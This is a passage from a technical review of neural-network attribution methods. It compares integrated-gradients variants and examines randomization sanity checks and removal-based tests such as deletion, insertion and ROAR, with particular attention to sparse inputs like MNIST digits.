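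With a zero baseline, a feature that is zero in the input stays fixed along the path and gets a score of zero. The order in which the active features change still affects their scores. Suppose a spam filter computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − 1.1x2), where x1 and x2 are each 1 if an email contains a particular suspicious word. For an email with both words, integrated gradients gives x1 a score of 0.48 and x2 a score of 0.52. Guided integrated gradients changes x1 first because its slope is smaller. The output saturates when x1 reaches 1, so x1 gets a score of 1 and x2 gets 0, even though x2 has the slightly stronger effect.

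### Adding coarse structure first

*Spectral Integrated Gradients*, published in May 2026, targets gradients that arise when fine detail enters the path too early. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, treat the difference between input and baseline as a matrix, one per color channel. A singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of simple patterns:

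x − x′ = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

Each pattern is the product of a column u_k and a row v_k, and the singular value σ_k gives its strength. Strong patterns usually contain the broad structure of a photograph and weak ones its texture. The path fades in pattern k between

s_k = (1 − ω)(1 − σ_k/σ_1) and s_k + ω

so the strongest patterns come first. The default overlap ω is 0.4, and ω = 1 gives ordinary integrated gradients.

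The main measure was the insertion score minus the deletion score, which is high if adding the top-ranked pixels quickly raises the class probability and removing them quickly lowers it. On ImageNet, the spectral version scored 0.342 for ResNet18, compared with 0.159 for integrated gradients, and 0.378 for InceptionV3, compared with 0.192. It did best of ten methods in seven of nine combinations of dataset and classifier, and took only 16% longer than integrated gradients. But much of the gain depends on the black baseline. With a blurred baseline, the scores for ResNet18 were 0.314 for the spectral version and 0.304 for integrated gradients.

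A sparse image does not stay sparse along this path. In a 2 × 2 image with three white pixels (value 1) and one black pixel (value 0), the strongest pattern alone gives the black pixel a value of 0.45, and adding the other pattern brings it back to 0. If the model's gradient with respect to that pixel differs between the rise and the fall, the pixel gets a nonzero score, even with a black baseline. That score might reflect a meaningful gap in a digit or only noise from inputs unlike real digits.

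The decomposition helps little on other sparse inputs. A word-count vector contains only one pattern, so the method reduces to integrated gradients. For one-hot DNA with a zero baseline, each pattern is the set of positions that hold a particular letter. The path therefore adds the most common letter first, then the next most common, an order with no obvious biological meaning. If the four letters are about equally common, the path is almost straight.

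Kim and colleagues tested the method on text, using 500 examples from each of two film-review datasets. With the default overlap, it did worse than integrated gradients in three of four comparisons. They applied it to token embeddings, which are dense, so this did not test sparse inputs either.

### Dividing up each change in output

IDGI, short for important direction gradient integration, keeps an existing path but changes how each step divides the credit. Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, split each step into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. To a first approximation, only movement along the gradient changes the output, so they treat the scores from the perpendicular part as noise. If a step from x_j to x_(j+1) changes the output by d, and g is the gradient at x_j, the update rule is

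score_i ← score_i + d · g_i² / Σ_k g_k²

This raised the insertion score of integrated gradients by 0.08 to 0.15 on 11 ImageNet classifiers, for example from 0.348 to 0.478 for InceptionV3. It also improved guided integrated gradients in every test.

The perpendicular part adds nothing to the total, but that alone doesn't justify discarding it, because it can contain real contributions that cancel. For example, if f(x) = x1 − x2 and both features rise together from 0 to 1, integrated gradients gives (1, −1), while IDGI gives (0, 0) because the output never changes.

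The bigger problem for sparse inputs is that the rule no longer contains the factor x_i − x′_i, so a feature can get credit even when its value equals the baseline. Suppose that ten active features have slopes of 3σ and 990 empty ones have random slopes with standard deviation σ. The empty features then get about 92% of the total credit, whereas integrated gradients with a zero baseline would give them none.

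Entropy-regularized integrated gradients, or ERIG, appeared in November 2026 and builds on IDGI. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, look for the most even division of credit that still favors features with large squared slopes. The solution gives feature i this share of each change in output:

exp(g_i²/τ) / Σ_k exp(g_k²/τ)

The temperature τ controls how even the shares are, and the researchers mostly use τ = 3. Because exp(0) is 1, even a feature that doesn't affect the network's output gets a share, which violates the dummy axiom. With ten active features of slope 2 and 990 empty ones of slope 0, the empty features would get 96% of the credit.

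The table compares the methods on the toy model, using the input (1, 0, 0, 0) and a zero baseline for the methods that need one.

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients, guided or spectral | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Split IG | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IDGI | 1.36 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| ERIG, τ = 3 | 1.01 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

IDGI and ERIG both rank the untrained x4 above x3, which the model learned to use. They also give x2 and x3 the same sign, although the absence of x2 raises the output and the absence of x3 lowers it.

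### Is a cleaner map more faithful?

If the speckle reflects what the network does, removing it makes the explanation worse. Myana and colleagues provide data on this question because they measured noise separately from performance on removal tests. Their noise index is the negative logarithm of the estimated variance of the speckle, so higher values mean less noise. These are averages over their six ImageNet classifiers:

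| Method | Noise index | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 6.9 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Guided | 7.8 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.2 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| IDGI | 10.2 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| ERIG | 19.1 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

For all six classifiers, SmoothGrad's maps were less noisy than those of integrated gradients but did worse on both insertion and deletion. Some of the gap may arise because integrated gradients multiplies by the input and SmoothGrad does not. Guided integrated gradients also reduced noise but did worse on deletion for all six. IDGI improved on all three measures, so reducing noise does not have to make a map less faithful. Removal tests have flaws, but these results are enough to show that a map that looks clean still needs to be tested.

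ERIG's large lead on the noise index brought almost no gain over IDGI in the removal tests. The index also depends on the size of the scores. Dividing every score by 1,000 would raise it by 6 without changing how the map looks, and ERIG's scores tend to be small because it spreads the change in output over all the pixels. The same problem affects the headline claim that ERIG's maps are about 55 times as stable as the next-best method's. On the one stability measure that corrects for the size of the scores, the advantage ranged from 1.4 to 13 times. A very high temperature would make the map very stable but useless, because the shares would be almost identical.

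Matching the object is not a reliable sign of faithfulness either. Myana and colleagues tried a version of ERIG that restores the sign of each slope. This change raised the overlap with the objects' outlines from 0.11–0.16 to 0.18–0.25, depending on the classifier, but worsened the deletion scores from 0.33–0.56 to 0.70–0.80.

### Smoothing the function and forcing sparse maps

Zhang and Farnia, in *MoreauGrad*, replace the function with a smoother one, its Moreau envelope:

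f_ρ(x) = min over y of [ f(y) + ‖y − x‖² / (2ρ) ]

The optimization finds the point y* near x that minimizes the class score plus a penalty for distance from x. The attribution is the gradient of the envelope, (x − y*)/ρ. Zhang and Farnia prove that a small change in the input can change the attribution only by a limited amount if f does not curve downward too sharply. ReLU networks can violate this condition, so Zhang and Farnia propose first smoothing f with random noise, which gives the empty features nonzero values, as in SmoothGrad.

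A second version, Sparse MoreauGrad, adds the penalty η · Σ_i |y_i − x_i|, which sets small scores to exactly zero. Zhang and Farnia report that their methods can outperform standard ones in sparsity and robustness on three sets of photographs. The penalty directly enforces sparsity and the smoothing directly enforces robustness, so these results provide little evidence about faithfulness.

Forcing a map to be sparse is different from explaining a sparse input, because the penalty selects features by the size of their slopes, regardless of whether they are present or whether training determined their weights. In the toy model, the ordinary version returns the gradient, (2, −1, 0.5, 0.8). With η = 0.6, the sparse version gives (1.4, −0.4, 0, 0.2), so it deletes x3, which has a trained weight, and keeps x4, which does not. In a larger input with 990 empty features whose slopes are purely random,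 a cutoff at three standard deviations still leaves about three of them in the map and deletes every active feature with a weaker effect.

### Training a smoother network

None of the methods above changes the weight on x4, but training can. Smilkov and colleagues added noise to the training images and found that this also made the maps look cleaner, on both MNIST and photographs. The maps looked best when they combined it with SmoothGrad. For a linear model with squared error, adding noise of variance σ² to the inputs changes the average error to

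(w · x − y)² + σ² · Σ_i w_i²

where y is now the correct output. The feature x4 is no longer always zero during training, so its weight gets updates. No real example needs that weight, so the added term shrinks it toward zero. The other weights shrink too, but the data hold them up.

Adversarial training has a similar effect, and the limit on the changes determines what kind of map it encourages. If L is the training error and each feature may change by at most ε, the worst case is approximately

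L(x) + ε · Σ_i |∂L/∂x_i|

If each input feature can change by at most a fixed amount, training on the worst-case change penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which favors gradients with many entries near zero. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, training penalizes the Euclidean length of the gradient, which shrinks the entries without favoring zeros. Norm-regularized adversarial training uses this correspondence to choose a limit, or a penalty on the changes, that gives the gradient the desired structure.

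On sparse inputs, such training can flatten the slopes at empty features, as it did in Shah and colleagues' ten-feature example. With one-hot DNA, ε must stay below 0.5, because a change of 0.5 can turn A and C into the same input.

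## Randomization tests of attribution methods

A clean attribution map is useful only if it depends on what the network has learned. Randomization tests check this by destroying what the network learned and recomputing the map. If the map hardly changes, it can't have been explaining what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two such tests, which they called sanity checks. One randomizes the network's weights, and the other trains the network on randomized labels.

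"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" motivates the tests with an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a neural network. The detector's output on a photograph looks much like some saliency maps. A person who sees the outline of a bird may take it for an explanation of the label "bird", although the outline would be the same for any label.

### The two tests

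For the weight test, the researchers replaced trained weights with small random numbers and compared the new map with the original for the same image. In the cascading version, they started with the last layer and worked back to the first, so that more and more of the network became random. In the independent version, they randomized one layer and left the others trained.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used an Inception v3 model trained on ImageNet and randomized its weights in 17 blocks. It also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, the convolutional network reached 99.2% accuracy and the fully connected network reached 98.7%.

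For the label test, the researchers shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and trained new networks until training accuracy exceeded 95%. A network can reach that accuracy on shuffled labels only by memorizing the training images, and it does no better than chance on new ones. The researchers then compared the attribution maps these networks produced for test images with those from networks trained on the true labels. They give the example of shuffling the diagnoses in a collection of CT scans. If an explanation stays the same after a network is trained on the shuffled diagnoses, it can't have been about the relationship between scans and diagnoses.

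They compared maps with four similarity measures:

- the rank correlation of the absolute scores
- the rank correlation of the signed scores
- the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows
- the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarize the directions of edges in each part of a picture

They used the last two only on ImageNet. To check that the measures don't produce high values by themselves, they compared 50 maps with random noise, and every average was within 0.005 of zero. However, this check doesn't rule out high values that arise because two maps of the same image can share that image as a factor, which pure noise does not contain.

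### Results by method

| Method | Randomized weights | Permuted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Absolute values stay similar, signed correlation falls to about 0 | Signs change, but the digit stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Map changes, but still marks most of the digit |

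SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially when the labels were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, failed the tests, as did guided backpropagation. For a network that estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same picture with trained weights as with random ones. This is expected, because the method partly reconstructs its input.

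Whether Grad-CAM passes the randomization tests depends on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that it passes, but on Inception v3 the structural similarity (SSIM) between its maps before and after randomization stayed as high as for Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and coarse, which may keep their SSIM high even when the highlighted area moves.

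For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the result depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs. The outline of a bird remained recognizable with several blocks of Inception v3 randomized. The absolute values also stayed correlated, but the signed correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Someone looking at a grayscale map would therefore miss a change that is obvious when positive and negative scores have separate colors. The effect was most prominent on MNIST.

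Some of the surviving structure comes from the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues show this with an untrained network that applies one 3 × 3 filter w to the image, passes the results through ReLUs, and adds them up. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

Σ_kl a_(i+k, j+l) · w_kl

where k and l run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. In a uniform area, neighboring ReLUs are all on or all off, so the gradient is constant. It varies only near edges. For a white digit on black, even the plain gradient of this untrained network outlines the digit, without any multiplication by the input.

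### How shared zeros inflate the correlation

On sparse inputs, the zeros alone can make absolute and signed results differ. None of the papers on these tests derives the size of this effect, but a short calculation shows that it follows the formula given earlier for random gradients.

Suppose that a share p of the features is active, that all empty features score zero, and that the two maps are unrelated on the active features. Rank the features by absolute score and express the ranks as fractions between 0 and 1, so that the average rank is ½. The empty features tie at (1 − p)/2, which is p/2 below the average. The active features spread evenly between 1 − p and 1, and their mean is (1 − p)/2 above the average. Both maps share this gap, so the covariance of their ranks is

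(1 − p) · (p/2)² + p · ((1 − p)/2)² = p(1 − p)/4

The variance within each map is this amount plus p³/12 for the spread of the active features. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

ρ = 3(1 − p) / (3(1 − p) + p²)

The correlation is 0.98 at p = 0.2, roughly the share of non-zero pixels in an MNIST digit. If the maps have a rank correlation of r on the active features, the numerator becomes 3(1 − p) + r · p². At this p, the overall correlation rises only from 0.98 to 1 as r goes from 0 to 1, so the test barely distinguishes unrelated maps from identical ones.

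With signed scores, the empty features rank in the middle and contribute nothing to the covariance. If the signs are random, the correlation is about 0. But the empty features still separate the positive and negative scores widely in the ranking, so the signed correlation mostly measures whether the signs agree. The table gives the expected correlations for p = 0.2, with equal numbers of positive and negative scores.

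| How the two maps compare on active features | Absolute, all features | Absolute, active only | Signed, all features | Signed, active only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated signs and sizes | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same signs, unrelated sizes | 0.98 | 0 | 0.996 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated signs, same sizes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Identical | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The test should therefore use only active features. It also helps to compute correlations for both the signed scores and their absolute values, because the signed correlation is 0 whenever the signs are unrelated, even if every score has kept its magnitude.

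### The reply from the inventors of integrated gradients

An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that networks with random weights produce explanations similar to those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about* (2018), whose full title repeats the workshop paper's. They traced the result for their method to the zeros shared by both sets of explanations and to the missing signs.

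One test randomized a convolutional network layer by layer and averaged the correlations between the original and new attributions over 50 MNIST digits. With a black baseline, black pixels always scored zero, so the correlation of absolute values over all pixels stayed close to 1. Over the non-zero pixels alone, it dropped sharply when the output layer was randomized, then leveled off at about 0.4. The correlation of signed values over all pixels fell to 0.

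The remaining 0.4 comes from the factor x − x′, which makes bright pixels score higher than dim ones in both maps. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied digits by pairs of random vectors and found an average correlation of 0.424 on the non-zero pixels. This value is the right benchmark for the absolute test on those pixels. A result near 0.42 means that the two gradients are unrelated, while a result well above it would mean that some of the pattern does not depend on the weights. In photographs, few pixels are exactly zero, so this shared factor is also more likely than shared zeros to explain the high absolute correlations.

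They also object to how the maps were displayed, because rescaling every map to the full range of brightness hides the size of its scores. By completeness, the scores add up to the change in the logit, and this total approached 0 as the weights became random. The scores therefore depend on the weights, but this is only weak support for the map, because a method that merely rescaled the input image until its pixels added up to the same total would respond in the same way.

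Sundararajan and Taly claim only that the workshop paper had not shown attributions to be untrustworthy. The signed comparisons in the later paper on sanity checks are consistent with their reply.

### The choice of task

A trained network and a random one may also respond to the same part of an image. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of the trained network highlights the digit. If a random network also responds mainly to the digit, its correct map looks similar. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) treats this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses, so a failure may be due to the task instead of the method.

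They designed tasks in which the trained network should ignore part of what a random network responds to:

- **Half digits:** The network decides whether the lower half of an MNIST digit is missing.
- **Digits with shapes:** Some images contain a rectangle or a circle in addition to the digit. One network identifies the shape and another identifies the digit.
- **Pairs of photographs:** Each image combines a photograph from one group of five classes with a photograph from another group. Only the first group determines the label.

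On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. In the examples with two objects, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the object that determined the label.

This result refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, since a single task where the map depends on the model is a counterexample. It does not show that the method is as good as the gradient. Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye, and Shah and colleagues found that guided backpropagation highlighted the irrelevant block in BlockMNIST. A developer debugging an ordinary digit classifier still has a problem if the map would look the same with random weights. More generally, the test may be too easy to pass to separate good methods from bad ones, as Yona and Greenfeld also conclude.

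### Noise passes the test

A method that returned new random numbers every time would do extremely well on a randomization test, because its maps before and after would have nothing in common. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove this for SSIM. The index contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A gradient map that is noisy because of shattered gradients therefore gets a better score than a smoother one, even if both depend equally on what the network learned.

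A faithful attribution map also should not change completely when only the upper layers are randomized. Let the network be g(φ(x)), where φ is the layers that are still trained and g is the randomized ones. If φ ignores a feature, the whole network ignores it whatever g is, so the feature should score zero both before and after randomization.

Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose that one set of activations is at least K times as large as another, and random weights with a mean of zero feed both into a neuron. Binder and colleagues derive the probability that the weaker set contributes more. If the stronger set's contribution is positive, the probability is at most

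½ − (1/π) · arctan(K/γ)

where γ is the square root of the number of weak activations divided by the number of strong ones. With K = 10 and sets of equal size, this is about 3%. With four weak activations for every strong one, roughly the ratio of background to stroke in a digit, it is still only 6%. If the trained lower layers respond strongly to the stroke and weakly to the background, the stroke will probably dominate the output of the partly random network as well.

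Skip connections preserve even more of a network's original behavior. Randomizing one layer inside a block of ResNet-34 left the logits of the 1,000 classes strongly correlated with their original values, because the skip connection bypassed the random weights. An attribution map that changed completely would therefore have overstated how much the network had changed.

Binder and colleagues began this work because the randomization test and another kind of test gave conflicting results. When they replaced the highest-scoring patches of photographs with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, the reverse of the order in the randomization test. Some of these researchers helped develop LRP, which does poorly on the randomization test, but their mathematical arguments don't depend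 on that. They accept that attributions should respond to the weights, but recommend using the randomization test only to check whether a map changes at all, not to rank methods by how much it changes.

### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test. They first reversed the order of randomization, starting at the layer nearest the input so that no trained features remain. On ImageNet, the attributions from every method then changed more than they had in the original order, including those from guided backpropagation and a version of LRP that had seemed almost unaffected. In either order, randomizing a single layer reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, so accuracy does not measure how much of the trained network is left.

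The smooth version of the test reduces the advantage of noisy methods. It adds random noise to the input 50 times, averages the 50 maps for each network, and compares the averages. The SSIM of gradient-based methods rose substantially, which confirms that noise had helped them. But the gap between the best and worst methods shrank only slightly, from 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet18.

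Their efficient version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into 100 bins and computes the entropy

ξ = −Σ_i p_i · log p_i

where p_i is the share of scores in bin i. Entropy is high when the scores are spread evenly over the bins. The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy after randomizing the whole network:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

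The test assumes that randomizing a network's weights should make its explanations more disordered. It ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the opposite of the original finding. No method ranked first on every combination of network and dataset. In some settings, random scores, which the researchers included as a control, did slightly better than LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

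The entropy also doesn't depend on where the scores are. If randomization moved every high score from the digit to a corner, each bin would hold as many scores as before and the test would show no change. On sparse inputs, gradient × input also puts all the empty features in one bin, because they all score zero. With 81% of the pixels empty, the entropy can't exceed about 1.4 for any network, compared with 4.6 for a map that fills all the bins evenly.

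Hedström and colleagues scored each test's reliability from 0 to 1. A test scores well if its results hardly change under tiny disturbances of the inputs or weights but do change under severe ones. Averaged over the 16 combinations in their results, the original test scored 0.61, the smooth version 0.62 and the efficient version 0.65, so the revisions help a little but none of the three is close to 1.

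### Making the labels compete

Other researchers changed the attribution method instead of the test. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, noticed that gradient × input maps for different labels highlight many of the same pixels. Their remedy computes the map for every label and lets the labels compete for each pixel. The chosen label keeps its score at a pixel in only two cases:

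- The score is positive and no other label has a higher score there.
- The score is negative and no other label has a lower score there.

All other pixels get zero. If a pixel scores 0.4 for "3" and 0.5 for "8", it is set to zero in the map for "3", even though it raised the logit for "3".

Comparing labels makes sense only if their scores are on the same scale. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number λ multiplies the output by λ. Differentiating f(λx) = λf(x) at λ = 1 gives

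Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i = f(x)

so gradient × input divides each logit exactly among the pixels. With biases, the sum still rose roughly in line with the logit in VGG-19.

Gupta and Arora argue that a random network's map should go almost blank because, with k labels, the chosen label loses each pixel with probability 1 − 1/k. This counts only one of the two ways a label can keep a pixel, which are to have the highest score when that score is positive or the lowest when it is negative. If the scores are independent and as likely to be negative as positive, each happens with probability about 1/k for large k, so the chosen label loses about 1 − 2/k of the pixels. The difference doesn't matter for 1,000 classes, but for the ten digits about 80% of the active pixels go blank instead of 90%, and with two classes only a quarter do.

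The competitive map of a bird became almost blank as soon as any layer of VGG-19 was randomized, while the gradient × input map still showed the bird. Competition also removed much of the bird from LRP maps. In the label test, a version of AlexNet memorized shuffled MNIST labels with over 98% training accuracy. Its gradient × input map of a 3 still showed the digit, but the competitive map did not.

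These results come from example pictures, and the rule almost guarantees them, since it deletes most scores whenever the labels' gradients are unrelated. A blank map is useful as a sign that the network has no consistent evidence for the label. But passing the test doesn't show that the scores that survive in a trained network are right. The method also needs one backward pass per label, or 1,000 for ImageNet. An empty feature scores zero for every label, so competition can't show that its absence mattered.

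### When similarity measures disagree

Kokhlikyan and colleagues concluded that attributions are more sensitive to randomization in text than in images. They measured similarity mainly by SSIM for images and by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of scores, for text. In the rank correlations they report in an appendix, integrated gradients on Inception fell to about zero once the last layer was randomized, with or without the factor x − x′. The median for BERT was also close to zero. Images and text therefore had similar results by rank correlation, so the reported contrast depends partly on using SSIM only for images.

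The label randomization test compares attributions from a network trained on the true labels with those from a network trained on shuffled labels. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the input and a baseline. On MNIST, it still showed the digit after training on shuffled labels, while the average gradient without this multiplication looked random. For film reviews, the highlighted words differed clearly between the two networks.

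Randomizing a network can also make the attribution itself inaccurate. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured the infidelity of integrated gradients on Inception. Infidelity is the squared error when the attribution scores are used to predict how the output responds to changes in the input. It rose from about 3 for the trained network to over 12 million when the upper layers were random. They suggest the random network is less smooth, so the usual number of steps no longer approximates the integral well. Larger outputs could also raise the error, because infidelity isn't scaled to the size of the output. It is worth checking completeness on the random network before counting a changed map as a pass.

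*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) shows that the measures can give very different results. Angelakis tested a small transformer for medical images that produces its own map of the evidence in each of 196 patches. The table compares the maps before and after randomizing all the weights, with results averaged over 28 images. Overlap is the share of the top-scoring 10% of patches that stayed the same, which would be about 0.10 by chance.

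| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| RISE, which masks random areas | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

By cosine similarity, the network's own map hardly changed, but its ranking of the patches did not survive at all. Angelakis explains that cosine similarity is unreliable for smooth maps without negative scores. For two unrelated maps of this kind, with the same mean m and standard deviation s, it is about

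m² / (m² + s²)

Two unrelated attribution maps have a cosine similarity of about 0.96 if their scores vary by only 20% around their mean. Subtracting the mean from each map before comparing them would remove this effect.

The reported numbers don't support Angelakis's claim that integrated gradients is the most clearly sensitive method on all the measures. Integrated gradients had the lowest cosine similarity, but its top patches overlapped more than twice as much as expected by chance, and more than those of the network's own map or RISE. The input factor may explain this overlap, since it favors the same patches whatever the weights are.

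### Interpreting a pass or a failure

Passing the weight test shows only that a map depends on the weights, whether or not training changed them. In the toy model, x4's slope of 0.8 is left over from initialization, because training never updated its weight. Replacing all the weights with new random numbers changes that slope too, so the saliency map passes at x4 as well as at the features the model uses. Even a map made up entirely of starting weights would pass. The test can't detect the noise on empty features that makes gradients unreliable on sparse inputs.

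Comparing a network with a retrained copy helps to interpret a pass on a randomization test. Woerl and colleagues found that the gradient maps of two well-trained copies of ResNet18 had a similarity of only about 0.26. If a random network's map has a similarity of 0 to the original, most of that difference would also have appeared with a second network that had learned the task equally well. A pass is more convincing if the method's maps agree across retrained copies and differ from those of random networks.

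Failing a randomization test is stronger evidence than passing one, provided that the maps from the trained and randomized networks are not similar because of shared zeros, discarded signs, layers that were not randomized, or a task on which both networks should respond to the same thing. On a sparse input, a developer can rule out most of these causes by randomizing every layer, comparing signed and absolute scores on the active features, and using the input multiplied by random vectors as a benchmark. If the maps are still more alike than the benchmark maps are, part of what they show comes from the input or the architecture, and that part doesn't show what the network learned.

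The label test is narrower. A faithful map of a network that has memorized shuffled labels may highlight the strokes of a digit because the network used those strokes to recognize individual training images. If the map looks the same as one from a network trained on true labels, a doctor or biologist can't use it to learn how the features relate to the outcome, but both maps may still correctly show which pixels each network used.

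## Tests by removing features and by known answers

Randomizing a network's weights can show that an attribution map depends on them, but not that its highest scores fall on the features that matter. To check the scores, researchers either remove high-scoring features and measure how the output changes, or build a task in which they already know which features matter.

### Deletion and insertion curves

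A deletion test ranks the features by score, replaces them in that order, highest first, with a fill value such as black, and plots the output against the share of features replaced. A good ranking makes the output fall early, so the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts from an input made entirely of fill values and restores the features in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. Many researchers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still scores methods this way on 1,000 images. It uses two kinds of fill because earlier work had found the result sensitive to such settings.

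The fill value matters because it creates inputs unlike any in the network's training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites a comparison in which the ranking of six attribution methods varied with the fill value. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a deliberately wrong map, called Fake-CAM, that can outscore leading methods on existing tests.

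### What goes wrong on sparse inputs

Setting an empty feature to zero changes nothing. If a map ranks the empty features first, the deletion curve stays flat until all of them have been removed, however well the map orders the rest. A method that scores only active features therefore has a large advantage.

An average MNIST digit has 150 non-zero pixels out of 784. Suppose each contributes equally to the output and removed pixels are filled with black.

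| Ranking | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Active pixels first, in random order | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| All pixels in random order | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Empty pixels first | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The ranking in the top row uses no information about the network. Anyone could produce it by multiplying the image by random numbers and taking absolute values, so these scores are a better control than purely random ones. Removing only active features also solves the problem.

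Neither fix tests the scores of absent features. In the toy model, the absence of x2 raises the output by 1, but a deletion test that replaces features with zero cannot detect this. The tester would have to switch x2 on, preferably in combinations that occur in real data.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, ran into the advantage of active features when they tested their own method, FullGrad. They start from the fact that the output of a ReLU network equals

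f(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ_j b_j · ∂f/∂b_j

where the b_j are the biases. Gradient × input covers only the sum over inputs. FullGrad takes absolute values of the bias terms in each convolutional layer, enlarges them to the size of the image, and adds them to the gradient × input map.

Their test blackened the lowest-scoring pixels and measured the relative change in the output, so a good map is one that causes little change. They chose this order because blackening the highest-scoring pixels of photographs often disturbed the network no more than blackening random ones. On ImageNet, FullGrad caused the least change. On MNIST, integrated gradients did best:

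| Pixels removed | Random | Gradient | Integrated gradients | FullGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 70% | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that integrated gradients does well on MNIST because the pixels are either black or white and "removed" pixels are set to black. The arithmetic supports this, because with a black baseline the black pixels, which make up 81% of an average digit image, all score zero. Removing the lowest-scoring 50% or 70% of pixels therefore replaces black with black in nearly every image, and random numbers multiplied by the image would do equally well. Only the bottom row tests how the methods rank the pixels in the strokes. Integrated gradients still leads there, but the standard deviations are about 0.3, nearly three times its lead over FullGrad.

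Filling removed pixels with a value other than black causes a different problem. In *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022) trained networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, ranked pixels by the gradient of the training error, and replaced the top-ranked pixels with the dataset's mean value. After they replaced the top 30%, accuracy was 67% with absolute gradients, 44% with signed gradients and 22% with gradient × input, compared with 99.9% when pixels were chosen at random. Guessing would give about 50%, so accuracy below that means the altered images were misleading the network. The test was then measuring how well a ranking finds changes that fool the classifier, rather than how much evidence was lost.

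They don't explain why gradient × input did best. A likely reason is that MNIST is usually normalized so that the mean is 0. Gradient × input then estimates the effect of exactly the change the test makes, which is to move a pixel from its value to 0. The fill also changed the results when almost all the pixels were removed. With only two of the 784 pixels left, the network was right 99.5% of the time if the rest were set to the mean, but 78.7% of the time if they were set to black.

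### Removing features and retraining

Retraining the network on the altered images removes the surprise of the fill. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call this remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels with the dataset's average color.
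3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the ranking.

Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.7% to 0.5%. Retraining the network on such images raised its accuracy to 63.5%. Most of the original drop came from the network's unfamiliarity with the replacement pixels, because the remaining 10% still held most of the information.

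They also tried an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and a ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, as it would under a good ranking, but with retraining it held steady until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

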